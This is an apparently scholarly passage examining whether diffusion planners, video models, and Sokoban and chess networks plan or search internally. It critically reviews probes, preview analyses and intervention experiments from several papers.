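In *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) built *Decision Diffuser* on this method. They label each training trajectory with its return, scaled between 0 and 1, and hide the label a quarter of the time. To plan, they condition on a return of 1, with ω between 1.2 and 1.8. The denoiser generates only the states, and a second network infers the action that leads from each state to the next. *Muninn* (2026), which speeds up diffusion planners, still uses this design as one of its test cases.

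On nine standard datasets of simulated walking, *Decision Diffuser* scored 81.8 on average, against 75.3 for *Diffuser*. Guidance explains only part of the difference. Ajay and colleagues tested a version of *Diffuser* on a one-legged hopping robot, with classifier-free guidance in place of its separate guide. The score rose on two of the robot's three datasets but fell from 96.8 to 76.5 on the third. When the model generated only states and left the actions to the second network, the score on that third dataset rose to 100.

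Generating a plan takes 100 denoising steps, with two predictions per step, and about 1.26 seconds. Reusing the previous plan, as *Diffuser* can, cuts this to 40 steps and 0.48 seconds without loss.

Ajay and colleagues suggest that this sampling implicitly performs dynamic programming. In their example, the data contained 500 trips from A to B and 500 from B to C, and the model produced a nearly straight route from A to C. This result is useful, but it is weak evidence of dynamic programming. Their denoiser has the same architecture as *Diffuser*'s, which works mainly from neighboring time steps, so it could join two trips where they meet without computing the value of any state.

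### Which distribution does guidance sample?

With a perfect denoiser, ω = 1 and enough steps, the sampler draws from the posterior. With ω = 2, its samples deviate from p(x) p(y | x)², the distribution one would expect from the courier table, because the program applies the formula to noisy drafts. Geyfman and colleagues found the same mismatch for doubled guides.

The single-number example is simple enough to work out exactly. Take the prior N(0, 1) and the guide that is highest at 3, assume a perfect denoiser, and let the number of steps grow without limit:

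| Distribution | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior (ω = 1) | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Intended result for ω = 2 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| Actual result, sampler that adds fresh noise at each step | 2.25 | 0.29 |
| Actual result, sampler that adds no noise after the start | 2.43 | 0.25 |

In this example, both samplers overshoot the intended mean and produce plans that are too alike. Their distributions also differ from each other, so ω alone doesn't determine the distribution. *Decision Diffuser* departs further from the intended distribution by halving the variance of the noise at each step. This raised the score on one hopping dataset from 107.1 to 111.8, while removing the noise entirely lowered it to 104.3. In practice, users choose these settings based on how well the plans work rather than how closely they match a particular posterior.

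The loop compares two predictions for the same draft and never compares one plan with another. Its only explicit operations are a subtraction and a multiplication, and all the information it uses about which plans earn high returns is in the weights.

### Moving the loop into training

Training a network can also make a loop unnecessary. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a slow sampler's results in fewer steps. A student of a classifier-free sampler, for instance, can learn the combined prediction directly, so each step needs one network run instead of two. A noise hypernetwork learns to supply starting noise that leads to a high-scoring sample, which removes the need to try many starts.

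The chart of classic algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020) has an empty space for amortized plans. *Amortizing Trajectory Diffusion with Keyed Drift Fields* (Puthumanaillam and Ornik, 2026) describes a network that fits there because it generates a whole trajectory in one pass. The network is trained without a teacher. For each plan it generates, the training program averages recorded plans with similar starting states and subtracts the average of other generated plans with similar starting states. It then trains the network to shift its plan in the resulting direction.

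The network takes 2 milliseconds to produce a plan, while *Diffuser* takes 149. Its average score over six walking datasets was 90.7, compared with 82.6 for *Diffuser*. In a medium-sized maze with a four-legged robot, it scored 67.6 and *Diffuser* scored 31.9, but the value-learning method IQL scored 70.0.

Measuring similarity over starting states is essential to the method. When Puthumanaillam and Ornik measured it over whole trajectories instead, the walking score fell to 2.9. But because the formula's averages depend only on the starting states, the training signal vanishes as soon as the generated plans have the right average. If half the plans pass the pillar on the left and half on the right, their average is the same as if all of them ran into it. Other parts of the system must therefore contribute to the good scores in mazes.

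This training removes the denoising loop, but it doesn't replace a search for high reward, because the network learns from recorded behavior. The time saved leaves room to add that search back with best-of-N sampling and a learned scorer. With 64 candidates, this takes 5 milliseconds, compared with 280 for *Diffuser*.

Even if the teacher searches, the student's success doesn't show how the student works. A courier table trained on the choices of best-of-10 would do exactly as well as that search without comparing any routes. A large network trained on the same choices might also store the percentages, or it might estimate each route's chance of success and compare the estimates within a single run. Changing the deadline would reveal that the table only stores answers, but a network that takes the deadline as an input may have stored an answer for the new deadline too.

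## When during denoising is the route chosen?

A one-pass policy produces only activations between the query and the plan. A denoiser that runs 40 times also produces 40 drafts of the plan, so an experimenter can check when the route stops changing.

### Previewing the finished sample

Early drafts are nearly all noise, and looking at them directly is not much use. Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, instead calculated a preview of the finished sample from each draft. Their notation runs time backwards, from t = 1 (pure noise) to t = 0 (finished), so a draft is

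xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

where x₀ is the finished sample and ε is the noise. The denoiser predicts v = ε − x₀, the direction from the sample to the noise. Subtracting t times this direction takes the noise out:

x̂₀ = xₜ − t·v(xₜ, t)

Suppose one entry of the sample should end at 4 and its noise is −1. At t = 0.8, its value in the draft is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0. The correct direction is the noise minus the final value, −1 − 4 = −5. Subtracting 0.8 times this direction from the draft value recovers the final value, 0 − 0.8 × (−5) = 4.

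A denoiser can only predict an average direction, so the preview is the average of all the finished samples that the draft could still become. *Correction Training for Diffusion Models* (2026) also treats it this way. If half of those samples pass the pillar on the left and half on the right, a video preview shows two faint robots. The route has been chosen once only one robot remains in the preview.

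Using the drafts themselves to date the choice can give a very different answer. In *TACIT*, Medeiros (2026) trained a network to turn a picture of an unsolved maze into a picture of the solved one, and reported that the solution stays invisible for the first 68% of the process and then appears along the whole route within the next 2%. But the drafts are blends of those two pictures. In a straight-line blend, every pixel on the route turns from white to red at the same rate, so the whole route becomes detectable at once, even if the network had already chosen it on its first run.

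### Video models in mazes

Newman and colleagues gave two general-purpose video models, Wan2.2-14B and HunyuanVideo-1.5, a picture of a maze and a text prompt, with no further training. In most of the mazes, an elf starts in one corner of a grid and has to reach a gift without stepping on a frozen lake. The grids ranged from 4×4 to 10×10, and a second benchmark added mazes with other textures and rules, bringing the total to more than 480.

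Each preview was compared with the final video by counting the changed pixels in each grid cell over all frames and taking the cosine similarity of the two resulting maps. The similarity is 1 if the motion is distributed identically across the cells and 0 if no cell has motion in both videos. Over 163 mazes of size 4×4, Wan's previews at step 5 of 40 already had an average similarity of 0.93 to the final video, and by step 10 the match was nearly perfect. HunyuanVideo takes only 8 steps, but its similarity curve looks much the same when plotted against the fraction of steps completed.

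The 93% is an average similarity, not the share of mazes in which the route was final. The map leaves out the goal, so a six-move route covers six cells on it. If the elf spends equal time in each cell, two such routes that differ in one cell are about 83% similar. An average of 93% could therefore mean that 60% of the routes were final at step 5 and the rest still had one cell to change.

Even so, little noise has been removed by step 5. Wan's schedule removes noise slowly at first, and under the usual formula for its settings, the draft is still about 97% noise after five steps. Image models settle their layout at a similar noise level. In an example from *Same Seed, Different Picture?* (2026), a woman's pose and hat are already set at about 97% noise.

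Newman and colleagues also tried to change the route partway through. They took the preview at some step, mixed it with fresh noise to return it to that step's noise level, and continued denoising. The new video's motion map differed from the original's by at most 25%, while those of videos from different seeds (the numbers that determine the starting noise) differed by 68%. Starting again with a new seed is therefore more likely to produce a different route.

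### Screening routes early

If a bad route is already visible at step 5, there is no point in running the other 35 steps. Newman and colleagues' screening method denoises many seeds for a few steps, scores their previews and finishes only the best. With a budget of 400 function evaluations, best-of-N can finish ten videos, while screening can give 73 seeds five evaluations each, which takes 365, and use the remaining 35 to finish the most promising one.

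The verifier, a small program that scores the previews, receives the positions of the elf, the gift and the obstacles. Its formula is

score = 1 − d(end, goal) / d(start, goal) − 0.5 λ

where d counts the rows and columns between two cells, ignoring obstacles, and λ is the share of frames in which the elf is on an obstacle. A legal route that reaches the gift scores 1. If the gift is six cells away, a legal route that stops one cell short scores 0.83, but a route that reaches the gift with a fifth of its frames on a lake scores 0.90. The verifier can therefore prefer an illegal route when no seed offers a complete legal one.

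In a separate test of the verifier, Newman and colleagues compared it with random choice and with an oracle that succeeds whenever any seed in the pool does:

| Maze size | Random choice | Verifier's top two | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.7% | 90.7% | 92.0% |
| 6×6 | 14.9% | 41.0% | 51.3% |
| 8×8 | 3.9% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 10×10 | 1.8% | 9.9% | 11.3% |

The verifier's two picks explain only part of its lead. Even if the random column is for a single pick, two random picks would solve at most 65% of the smallest mazes. At an equal budget of 400 evaluations, screening beat best-of-N by 10 to 12 percentage points at every size. The saving in actual time was smaller because turning a preview into pixels also takes time. At the same accuracy, screening was 3.2 times faster than best-of-N on the smallest mazes and 1.1 times faster on the largest.

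In this system the video model generates routes, and a verifier, which is a program with a map, scores them and chooses one. The verifier accounts for the large gap between the first two columns. The oracle column shows the limit of what the model contributed, since no verifier can pick a route that the model never generated. On a 6×6 maze that required a 12-move detour, no seed produced a working route, so screening also failed.

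Voting among rough videos can select a good route without a map. In *Sketch, Don't Paint*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) used Wan-R1, a smaller Wan model with extra training on mazes. They generated complete but rough videos in 8 steps each instead of 50, and stopped as soon as three videos showed the same route. They ignored videos in which the ball never reached the goal. This method found the shortest route in 84.0% of mazes with 39 denoising steps on average, compared with 74.4% for a single 50-step video. Using the answer key to choose among ten rough videos would have reached 84.7%, so a verifier could have added almost nothing.

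Voting works if the right route is more common than any particular wrong one. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Lu and colleagues found that when one seed gave a wrong route, another seed repeated it 55% of the time, and voting did no better than a single full video. Success rose from 77.9% to 84.7% when a program removed illegal moves before the vote. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026) combines voting with previews by stopping every seed early and taking the consensus of the answers visible at that point.

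### Routes too long for one video

Wan reliably solves routes of up to nine moves, even on large grids, but its success rate drops below 10% at 13 moves. On 8×8 mazes, the correlation between route length and success was −0.81, while the number of lakes made almost no difference. Newman and colleagues suspect that the five-second video ends before the elf can arrive. If so, the video's length limits how much of a plan the model can show, and failure on long routes may be a poor measure of how far ahead it can plan.

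They address this by chaining up to three videos, starting each new one from the frame in which the elf has legally come closest to the gift. On mazes that need 10 to 13 moves, best-of-N succeeded 7% of the time, screening 16%, and screening with chaining 67%. On longer mazes, screening with chaining succeeded only 15% of the time.

The increase from 7% to 67% came from the whole system. The chained version could use 1,200 evaluations instead of 400, and the outside program chose where each new video should start. This search is greedy, so it cannot back out of a dead end.

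*ViDecide* (2026) deals with length by training video models to generate frames in order and stop when they are done. This approach did better than denoising a fixed number of frames together on every benchmark the paper reports. The jointly denoised videos failed mostly because they showed illegal moves.

### Several routes in one preview

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, argue instead that denoising itself works like a breadth-first search, which explores many branches at once and prunes the bad ones. Their early previews often showed several routes, all but one of which later faded. They inspected 200 examples by hand, and 72% showed either this or several superimposed versions of an object. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) reports the same pattern in a video model and an image model.

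However, a preview that averages over the remaining possibilities would show several routes even if the model never scored or compared them. Wang and colleagues reply that the candidates make sense for the task, unlike ordinary blur, and that they are more common in a model trained on puzzles. Neither point settles the matter, because an average of sensible videos would also contain sensible routes, and training on puzzles would make those routes more sensible.

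A better test is whether the changes improve the answer, as they should if the network is searching for a good one. *VGI-Bench* (2026) applied it to 117 puzzle videos from four models, labeling how the visible answer changed between previews:

| Steps compared | Unchanged | Wrong to another wrong answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 70.1% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
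| 4 and 10 | 69.2% | 23.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| 10 and 20 | 75.2% | 24.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 20 and 40 | 90.6% | 9.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The other previews were too blurred to read. No wrong answer became correct after step 4. This is evidence against a search that runs through all 40 steps, although the labels don't record whether a wrong answer that replaced another was closer to the correct one. The table is also evidence against a general rule that answers are final by step 5, since a quarter of them changed between steps 10 and 20. Small mazes seem to be an unusually clear case of choosing the route early.

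Wang and colleagues also replaced the whole draft with noise at a single step. The model's score fell from 0.685 to below 0.3, and steps 20 to 30 were the most sensitive. But the noise erases everything settled in earlier steps, so adding it at step 25 would lower the score whether the model was choosing the route at that step or had already chosen it.

In a more informative experiment, they ran the model on two arrangements of objects and, during the first denoising step, swapped the activations of one middle layer between the two runs. This was enough to reverse which object the model picked out. The first step therefore computes something that affects the answer, though picking out an object is much simpler than finding a route.

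### Early signs of quality in driving planners

Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, looked at activations instead of previews. They had three planners, Alpamayo 1.5, ReCogDrive-IL and HDP, each generate 16 candidate trajectories per traffic scene from different noise. They finished denoising every candidate and measured its quality. Then they trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of activations, to predict that quality from earlier stages of denoising.

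For Alpamayo, quality means a small average distance from the recorded car's path. On 498 test scenes, a linear probe of the starting noise picked the better of two candidates at close to the chance rate. A probe of the activations in the first of ten denoiser runs picked correctly for 64.7% of pairs when the planner had one camera and 59.2% when it had four.

The information about which trajectories are good may arise during the first run, or it may already be in the noise in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained small neural networks to extract it from the noise. The table gives the average error, in meters, of the candidate that each method chose.

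| Method of choosing | One camera | Four cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.76 | 1.98 |
| Linear probe of the noise | 3.79 | 2.09 |
| Nonlinear reader of the noise | 3.26 | 1.73 |
| Linear probe of the first run | 3.09 | 1.72 |
| Finished candidate nearest the group's average | 3.21 | 1.65 |
| Best candidate, known afterwards | 1.67 | 0.68 |

Before the denoiser has run, the nonlinear reader achieves about 75% of the first-run probe's improvement with one camera and 95% with four.

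The fifth row may explain this. Candidates near the middle of the group tend to be better than those at the edges. A nonlinear reader can detect that a candidate is near the middle, but a linear probe can't, because a weighted sum keeps rising or falling from one edge to the other. Even on Alpamayo's finished trajectories, linear probes did worse than random, while nonlinear readers did about as well as choosing the trajectory nearest the average. The first run may therefore put information about how typical a trajectory is into a form that a linear probe can use, without evaluating any routes.

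A given noise array can also have a similar effect across many situations. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) reports that robot policies often do better when they reuse one well-chosen array instead of drawing a new one each time.

On the other two planners, which are scored out of 100, the first run added more. For ReCogDrive-IL, methods that read the noise beat random choice by 0.39 points, while the first-run probe beat it by 1.03. That makes sense if a good trajectory has to suit the scene, because the first run is the first step that combines the noise with the scene. Oddly, the same probe ordered only 48.7% of pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. It could still choose well if it confused candidates of similar quality but avoided the really bad ones.

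Early selection has a practical use even if nobody knows what information the probe uses. Running the denoiser once on each of the 16 Alpamayo candidates and then finishing only one takes 25 denoiser runs, compared with 160 for finishing all 16. In simulated driving, selecting a candidate this way gave a higher average score than choosing one at random, but collisions were slightly more frequent.

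### Noise added later

Alpamayo's sampler adds no noise after the start, and waiting until the last run to choose a candidate brought no benefit. ReCogDrive-IL normally adds fresh noise at every step, and waiting increased the improvement over random choice from 1.03 to 1.39 points. When Zhang and colleagues turned off the later noise, the improvement was 1.93 points without waiting and 2.00 with waiting, a difference within the margin of error.

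This fits the idea that later noise partly determines how a candidate turns out. But turning that noise off also changed the candidates, so the comparison doesn't prove it. An experiment on faces in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026) shows how strong the effect can be. Two samplers started from different noise but received the same noise during denoising, and they produced almost identical faces. In samplers of this kind, the starting noise may have little influence on the final choice.

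### What determines the route?

Newman and colleagues conclude that the starting noise largely encodes the route. Their samplers add no further noise, so the same maze and seed always produce the same video. But any deterministic procedure would be equally repeatable, including a search. With a fixed seed, even the couriers' rejection sampler always draws the same routes, rejects the same ones and returns the same answer.

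A route that appears within a few steps could be explained in several ways. The network's early runs may compute a route for the maze in the picture, or the noise may select one of several routes that the weights already associate with such a maze. The network may also compare routes within a single run.

Noise probably affects the route most when training has left several routes plausible. Lu and colleagues found that Wan-R1's 8-step video followed the same route as its 50-step video from the same noise in 69.4% of mazes, and that it matched 50-step videos from other noise exactly as often. The maze therefore seems to determine most of the route in this model, which was trained on mazes. In Newman and colleagues' general-purpose models, different seeds gave very different routes.

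The results also make it unlikely that these models keep improving the route throughout denoising, but they don't show whether the early runs retrieve the route, construct it or choose it by comparing alternatives. All three would produce a settled preview at step 5.

In four of Newman and colleagues' test mazes, the gift is one cell away from the elf, with a lake in between and a legal detour of four or five moves. The elf took the detour in only 6% of the videos, and it crossed the lake in more than half of the failures. A network that checked alternatives against the rules should have found such a short detour, so the failures look more like a learned tendency to head straight for the goal. But four mazes is a small sample, and a search that gave too little weight to the rules would fail in the same way.

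### Many steps without much search

The number of denoising steps is a poor measure of how much search a sampler does. As in *Diffuser*, the steps all revise one array, and in the maze videos most of the revisions change the picture rather than the route. With one 8-step video per maze, Wan-R1 found the shortest route in 70.3% of mazes, only about four percentage points less often than with one 50-step video. Similarly, in robot control, *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) found that a two-step policy matched flow-based policies on the seven hardest of its tasks.

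A small number of steps doesn't rule out search either, since any comparison of routes would have to take place inside the denoiser's runs.

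## Can a trained network search internally?

The clearest evidence that a network can compare routes in its activations comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used trial and error to train a network to play Sokoban, without giving it a world model or a search program. It solved 99% of test levels, while an earlier system with a built-in world model solved 84%.

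Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior. They expected a planner to handle new levels, learn from little data and do better with more time, and their network did all three. They also asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that has learned to copy a planner's moves almost perfectly. Such a network would pass a purely behavioral test, though it might only have stored a mapping from states to moves. Later researchers therefore looked at the activations.

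### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

The network runs its three layers three times before each move, so nine layers of computation lie between the picture of the board and the action. Each layer has 32 channels, which are grids with one number for every square of the board. Their contents carry over from one move to the next.

Bush and colleagues showed that these grids contain a plan. They trained small linear probes to predict, from the activations for one square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. They then added the probes' direction vectors to the activations in levels with a short route and a long one. Editing the third layer made the agent walk the long route in 98.8% of trials and push a box along it in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

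Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a probe of this kind predicts at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happen. A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, used no probes, because 59 of the 96 channels store future moves directly. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

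The network builds these paths with kernels, small grids of weights that update each number from the numbers on nearby squares:

1. Some kernels respond to boxes and targets and put the first few moves next to them.
2. Others extend these beginnings one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The extension kernels carry these back along the path and erase its last moves.
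4. Where two directions compete for a square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left.

All four processes run at the same time, and working from both ends makes the plan grow faster. If a box has to move five squares along a corridor, the plan needs five arrows. A path that grows only from the box takes five rounds to add them, while two paths growing towards each other take three.

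The negative numbers let the network abandon a path that fails. In one level, a path growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction and hit a wall. Negative numbers then spread back towards the junction, and a new path grew in the other direction and met the one coming from the box. Forcing the numbers at that wall to be positive made the network keep a plan that ran through the wall. In cases from 512 levels, the same edit prevented the network from pruning the failed path 85.1% of the time in channels that store distant moves, but only 48.9% of the time in channels that store imminent moves, where negative numbers also have other functions.

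The competition between directions is easiest to see in a level with two equally good routes from a box to its target. Both routes appear in the activations at first, but one is slightly stronger and suppresses the other within about two moves. After the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

### Erasing the plan and adding time

If the path channels contain the plan, erasing them should make the network play much worse. The researchers erased only what a channel had carried over from earlier moves and let the network recompute the rest from the current board.

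| Channels erased | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row shows that the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. Editing the box channels also switched the agent's next move to a different, intended one in 86.3% of cases. For the channels that store the agent's own path, the figure was 53.2%, probably because this path matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

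Extra time also helps. When Taufeeque and colleagues held the board still for six steps at the start of each level, the success rate rose by 4.7%. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports the same gain for ten steps. During the pause, the plan their probe could read grew longer and more accurate. With more than 16 extra steps, the success rate fell slightly.

The original agent could not pause, but it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step lowered its reward. These circles seem to serve mainly to give the agent time to compute. Most came at the start of a level, and the plan improved about 60% faster during them than during other steps. Giving the agent six free computing steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with an equally long pause, the agent then followed the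 same path as it had after circling for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

A courier table returns its full answer at once, so this is good evidence that the network works out a plan for the current level. But it could do that by improving a single plan, without comparing alternatives.

### Does the Sokoban network propose, score and choose?

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. They looked for activations that represented the value of each plan and found none. The benefit of extra time also didn't correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, must examine. Four of the researchers later worked on *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which describes the competition between routes and counts the network as an optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues.

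The later analysis gives convincing evidence that the network generates alternative path segments and chooses between them where they conflict. The network doesn't need a list of complete plans, because all the segments share one map and compete square by square.

How the network scores routes is harder to determine. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so a score based on it should favor short routes. To test this, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. The network chose the long route, which reached the target with a stronger activation. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, the network chose the short one. So in normal play, short routes usually win because the network finishes building them sooner.

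The network compares routes by how strongly each has connected, and a route's cost affects the comparison only indirectly. This score is much cruder than the couriers' deadline, but it separates routes that work from routes that run into walls, and the network uses the difference to choose between them. If a programmer had written this procedure by hand, most people would call it a search, though a limited one.

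This account of how the network plays is also incomplete. The agent sometimes moves one box part of the way, then another, then returns to the first, and the researchers can't explain how the network decides when to switch. Much of the difficulty of Sokoban comes from choosing the order of the pushes, so the best-understood part of the network may not be the part that solves the hardest levels. Small, seemingly irrelevant changes to an obstacle can also change which route the network chooses.

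Four more networks of the same design developed the same parts, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run. But the design suits the puzzle unusually well, because its grid of memory cells maps onto the puzzle's grid of squares.

### Looking ahead in chess

A network can also look ahead without a loop. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a network with a tree search. Without the tree search, the network had to choose each move in a single pass through 15 layers, and it still played at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

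Jenner and colleagues collected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. Each has a single best line of at least three moves, beginning with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board on which the first move is no longer good. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could copy one square's activations from a run on the altered board into a run on the original.

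In the tenth layer, copying the activations of the square where the third move lands had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most damaging of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle had an effect equivalent to lowering it from 50% to only about 37%.

They also found a route by which the information travels. One attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often connects the landing square of the third move to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this single connection had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A probe could identify the landing square of the third move in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe of an untrained network.

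This is strong evidence that information about a later move affects the first one. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several. They also found no comparable effect for the opponent's reply, which a chess search has to consider because a move's value depends on the opponent's best reply. The replies in these puzzles may have been too obvious to matter. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's piece lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The look-ahead effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

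*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* examined 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of about one half. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. So the network has information about what both moves lead to.

That still isn't quite a comparison of two lines. The network's last operation turns the scores of all legal moves into probabilities that add up to one, so lowering the score of one of the two top moves raises the probability of the other. The network may follow each line separately and compare them only in this last operation, which would be a very small search of two candidates scored by their consequences. Or it may recognize two familiar tactical patterns, each of which happens to involve the square of a later move.

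Some of the results suggest pattern matching. The head that Jenner and colleagues found matters most when the opponent captures on the square of the first move and when checkmate is near. But it responds to the same arrangement of moves whether that arrangement comes early or late in the line, so it isn't tied to one depth. Information about the seventh move was detectable but weak. The study concludes that the results can't settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

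The network learned from games in which an earlier version of Leela used tree search, so it could have stored the results of those searches, learned to do a short search of its own, or both.

### Planned rhymes

Language models offer a simpler case of a goal that shapes earlier steps. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents a rhyme word before it begins the second line of a rhyming couplet. Later results on open models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) studied 23 models and found that editing such representations changes both the rhyme and the words that lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen could also steer the larger Qwen-3 models to a new rhyme. But when they gave the steered line, without its last word, to the unsteered model, the model returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases, a figure they note is inflated by their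 choice of examples. Steering had evidently done little to make the earlier words lead up to the new rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme at the line break in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it there. The other models kept using the rhyme word of the first line. A probe may therefore detect a rhyme that the model does not use in writing the line, and even a rhyme that it does use is only a goal, like "accountant" in the earlier example.

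### Does DiffuSearch search?

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, make the most direct claim that a diffusion model searches internally. Their chess model, DiffuSearch, works with symbols, so its "noise" consists of blanks. It chooses a move as follows:

1. Write down the current board, followed by blanks for the next four moves and the three boards between them.
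2. Let the network guess every blank.
3. Keep the guesses with the highest probability and blank out the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 20 steps in all, keeping more each time, and play the first move.

Ye and colleagues compared it with a one-step policy, which predicts only the next move, and with the same policy plus a tree search of 100 simulations per move. Move accuracy is the share of positions in which a player picks the same move as Stockfish, the engine that labeled the training data.

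| Player | Accuracy, 10,000 training games | Accuracy, 100,000 games | Rating, 10,000 games | Rating, 100,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step policy | 22.10% | 36.58% | 1075 | 1467 |
| Policy with tree search | 27.34% | 38.05% | 1186 | 1469 |
| DiffuSearch | 41.31% | 48.66% | 1728 | 1995 |

DiffuSearch is clearly the best of the three, although its lead in accuracy shrinks with more data. Ye and colleagues attribute the lead to implicit search, in which the network uses an imagined future to improve its next move. They also ran an experiment that casts doubt on this, by changing the futures in the training data while keeping Stockfish's choice for the next move:

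| Futures in the training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 22.10% |
| Random moves, random boards | 22.69% |
| Random moves, correct resulting boards | 39.47% |
| Stockfish's moves, correct resulting boards | 41.31% |

Training on random moves with correct boards gives about 90% of the improvement. The model learns to predict continuations in which both sides play at random. One such continuation is weak evidence of whether the first move was good, since a random opponent will usually miss the best reply. But the model also learns how moves change the board, which probably helps it judge positions even if it never looks several moves ahead.

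Other versions of the model support this reading. When Ye and colleagues trained it on future boards without the later moves, its accuracy was 41.19%, almost the same as with both. Training it on future moves without the boards lowered accuracy to 15.07%, below that of the one-step policy. Adding an estimate of who was winning, which a search would use as its score, didn't help.

DiffuSearch may still look ahead a short way. It predicts the board after its own first move almost perfectly, and it could use that board to revise the move. Its later predictions are much less reliable. With 10,000 training games, only about half of the moves it predicts for the fourth position are legal, though the predictions improve greatly with 100,000 games.

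Any computation DiffuSearch does about the future seems to happen mostly within a single run of the network. If the search took place in the denoising loop, more denoising steps should help a lot, but they helped only modestly, and adding layers to the network helped more. With one layer, DiffuSearch did worse than the one-step policy. With two it did better, and it kept improving as Ye and colleagues added more.

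Diffusion training may matter more than the loop. A network trained to predict the whole future at once reached only 20.61%, and one trained to predict it from left to right reached 27.39%. Diffusion training blanks out a different part of the future each time, so the network is trained to infer moves from later boards as well as boards from earlier moves.

DiffuSearch's win over tree search is also less impressive because the tree search relied on a poor learned value network to judge positions. That network chose the same move as Stockfish 21.45% of the time when used by itself, slightly less often than the policy it was supposed to improve. The tree search stopped improving after about 50 simulations, and Ye and colleagues suggest that errors in the value network accumulated. Stockfish, which is also a search program, was rated 2689 in the same tournament. DiffuSearch and the one-step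 policy both owe much of their strength to Stockfish's searches, which supplied their training labels, so the labels alone don't explain the gap between them.

The best evidence on the other side is that training on longer futures raised accuracy further. But Ye and colleagues mainly trained a separate model for each length, so the longer futures may have helped by teaching the network more about chess rather than by letting it search deeper. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could leave the future blank throughout sampling, or fill it with boards from another game, and check whether the first move gets worse. If it doesn't, the benefit of predicting the future came from training.

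### How much computation fits into one run?

DiffuSearch improves with more layers, which raises the question of how much planning a fixed number of layers can do. Each layer needs the results of the one before, so the number of layers limits how many operations a network can carry out in sequence. A layer can carry out many operations in parallel, but that doesn't help when each operation depends on the result of the previous one.

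Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and shuffles the cups many times. Anyone who watches each shuffle in turn can easily follow the ball. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which covers what certain circuits of fixed depth can compute. Most theorists believe the cup problem is outside this class. If so, no single transformer of this kind can solve it for every number of shuffles. Predicting the result of a long plan can be just as sequential. Unlike the lock problem of Gupta and colleagues, which requires too much total work, the cup problem requires little work, but that work has to be done in order.

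How much this matters for planning is disputable. The theorem is about problems that grow without limit, and a chessboard always has 64 squares. Many planning problems also need fewer sequential operations than they seem to. For example, to find which squares a robot can reach from each square of a 64-square maze, one can start with a table of all one-step moves. Combining the table with itself gives every trip of up to two steps, and each repetition doubles the maximum length, so six rounds cover every possible trip. Leela has 15 layers, and each of its attention heads connects every square with every other, so depth alone wouldn't prevent such a calculation.

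Planning far ahead in one pass requires a network wide enough to represent the alternatives. The maze table has only 4,096 entries, but in chess the alternatives are lines of play, and a typical position has about 31 legal moves, which gives more than 900,000 lines after four moves. A one-pass network can therefore plan far ahead if it can merge many alternatives into one map, as in a maze, but in a game like chess it has to ignore most of them.

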